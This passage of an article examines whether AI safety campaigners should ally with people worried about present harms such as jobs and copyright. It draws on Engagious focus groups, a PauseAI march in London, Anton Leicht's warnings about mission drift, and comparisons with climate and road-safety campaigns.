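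The choice of present harm matters too. The claim that AI is "making people dumber" did poorly in July because AI users didn't think it was happening to them. Engagious replaced it with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better.

A march in London in February 2026 brought together people with near-term and long-term concerns about AI. About 300 people walked past the offices of OpenAI and other technology companies in King's Cross. PauseAI's British branch organised the march with Pull the Plug and others. A year or so earlier, the branch had never drawn 50 people to a protest. It reported that the two groups were represented in equal numbers, and considered the march a great success for cooperation between the two camps.

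That is an organiser's assessment of its own event, and AI had also become much more prominent in the meantime, so nobody can say how many people the alliance added. A march is also an easy test of an alliance, because people can march together without agreeing on legislation. PauseAI US deals with that kind of disagreement by uniting people around a policy instead of a harm. Felix de Simone, one of its organisers, told Transformer that it welcomes anyone worried about AI for any reason, provided they support its proposed solutions.

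Supporters of a broad movement on AI often have climate campaigning in mind. Cathy Rogers of the Social Change Lab told Transformer that the climate movement's many groups and tactics work together because they share one goal, to slow and reverse warming. She wondered whether people worried about copyright, jobs and loss of control could ever agree on a single goal.

### Whether a broad movement would keep to its aim

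Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, warned in a September 2025 essay that people would join a mass movement for AI safety because of jobs, the environment or a dislike of technology companies, and that these concerns would gradually take it over. Politicians could then satisfy the movement with laws that do little to prevent catastrophe. A limit on data centres' water use, for example, would please many supporters without making any AI system easier to control.

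He also thinks useful safety rules change too fast for a mass movement to follow. He argues that if campaigners had united a few years ago behind a pause at the level of GPT-4, or behind rules for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, their demand would already be unworkable. Experts can drop an outdated proposal in a week, but a movement that does so may seem to betray its members. Road safety campaigners can point to the number of deaths when they move on from seat belts to speed limits, whereas nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction.

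In the focus groups, support for Engagious's safety policies did not depend on worry about catastrophe, which gives some reason to doubt that concern about present harms leads only to the wrong laws. People who care mainly about jobs may accept a rule meant for a different danger, at least when someone presents it to them, though they might not campaign for it.

Leicht's example of a successful movement also supports his opponents' case. He writes that the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union united people with very different motives behind a single policy. He thinks AI safety has no demand of that size, but PauseAI is named after one, and its British branch sees the name as a safeguard against drifting. PauseAI would then have the weakness he identifies in the Leave campaign, whose supporters could not easily be turned to another issue once they had won.

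He also worries that a movement built by well-funded organisations would make real public support look manufactured. Senators who rejected the moratorium trusted the opposition because it seemed spontaneous. Unpopular protesters could also damage the reputation of more moderate experts. The Social Change Lab's work on Insulate Britain, a group that blocked major roads, suggests a more mixed outcome. The public disliked the tactic, but according to Transformer, the Lab credits the protests with greatly raising the profile of home insulation, which helped moderate groups win policy changes.

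Leicht does not object to campaigning on present harms as such, but he would prefer many narrow organisations, each speaking for a specific interest group, such as workers or artists. His model is Encode, a youth group that has made progress with legislation against child sexual abuse material. Narrow groups are harder to take over, and a scandal in one does less harm to the rest. But a group of artists that wins a copyright law may see no reason to campaign about loss of control afterwards.
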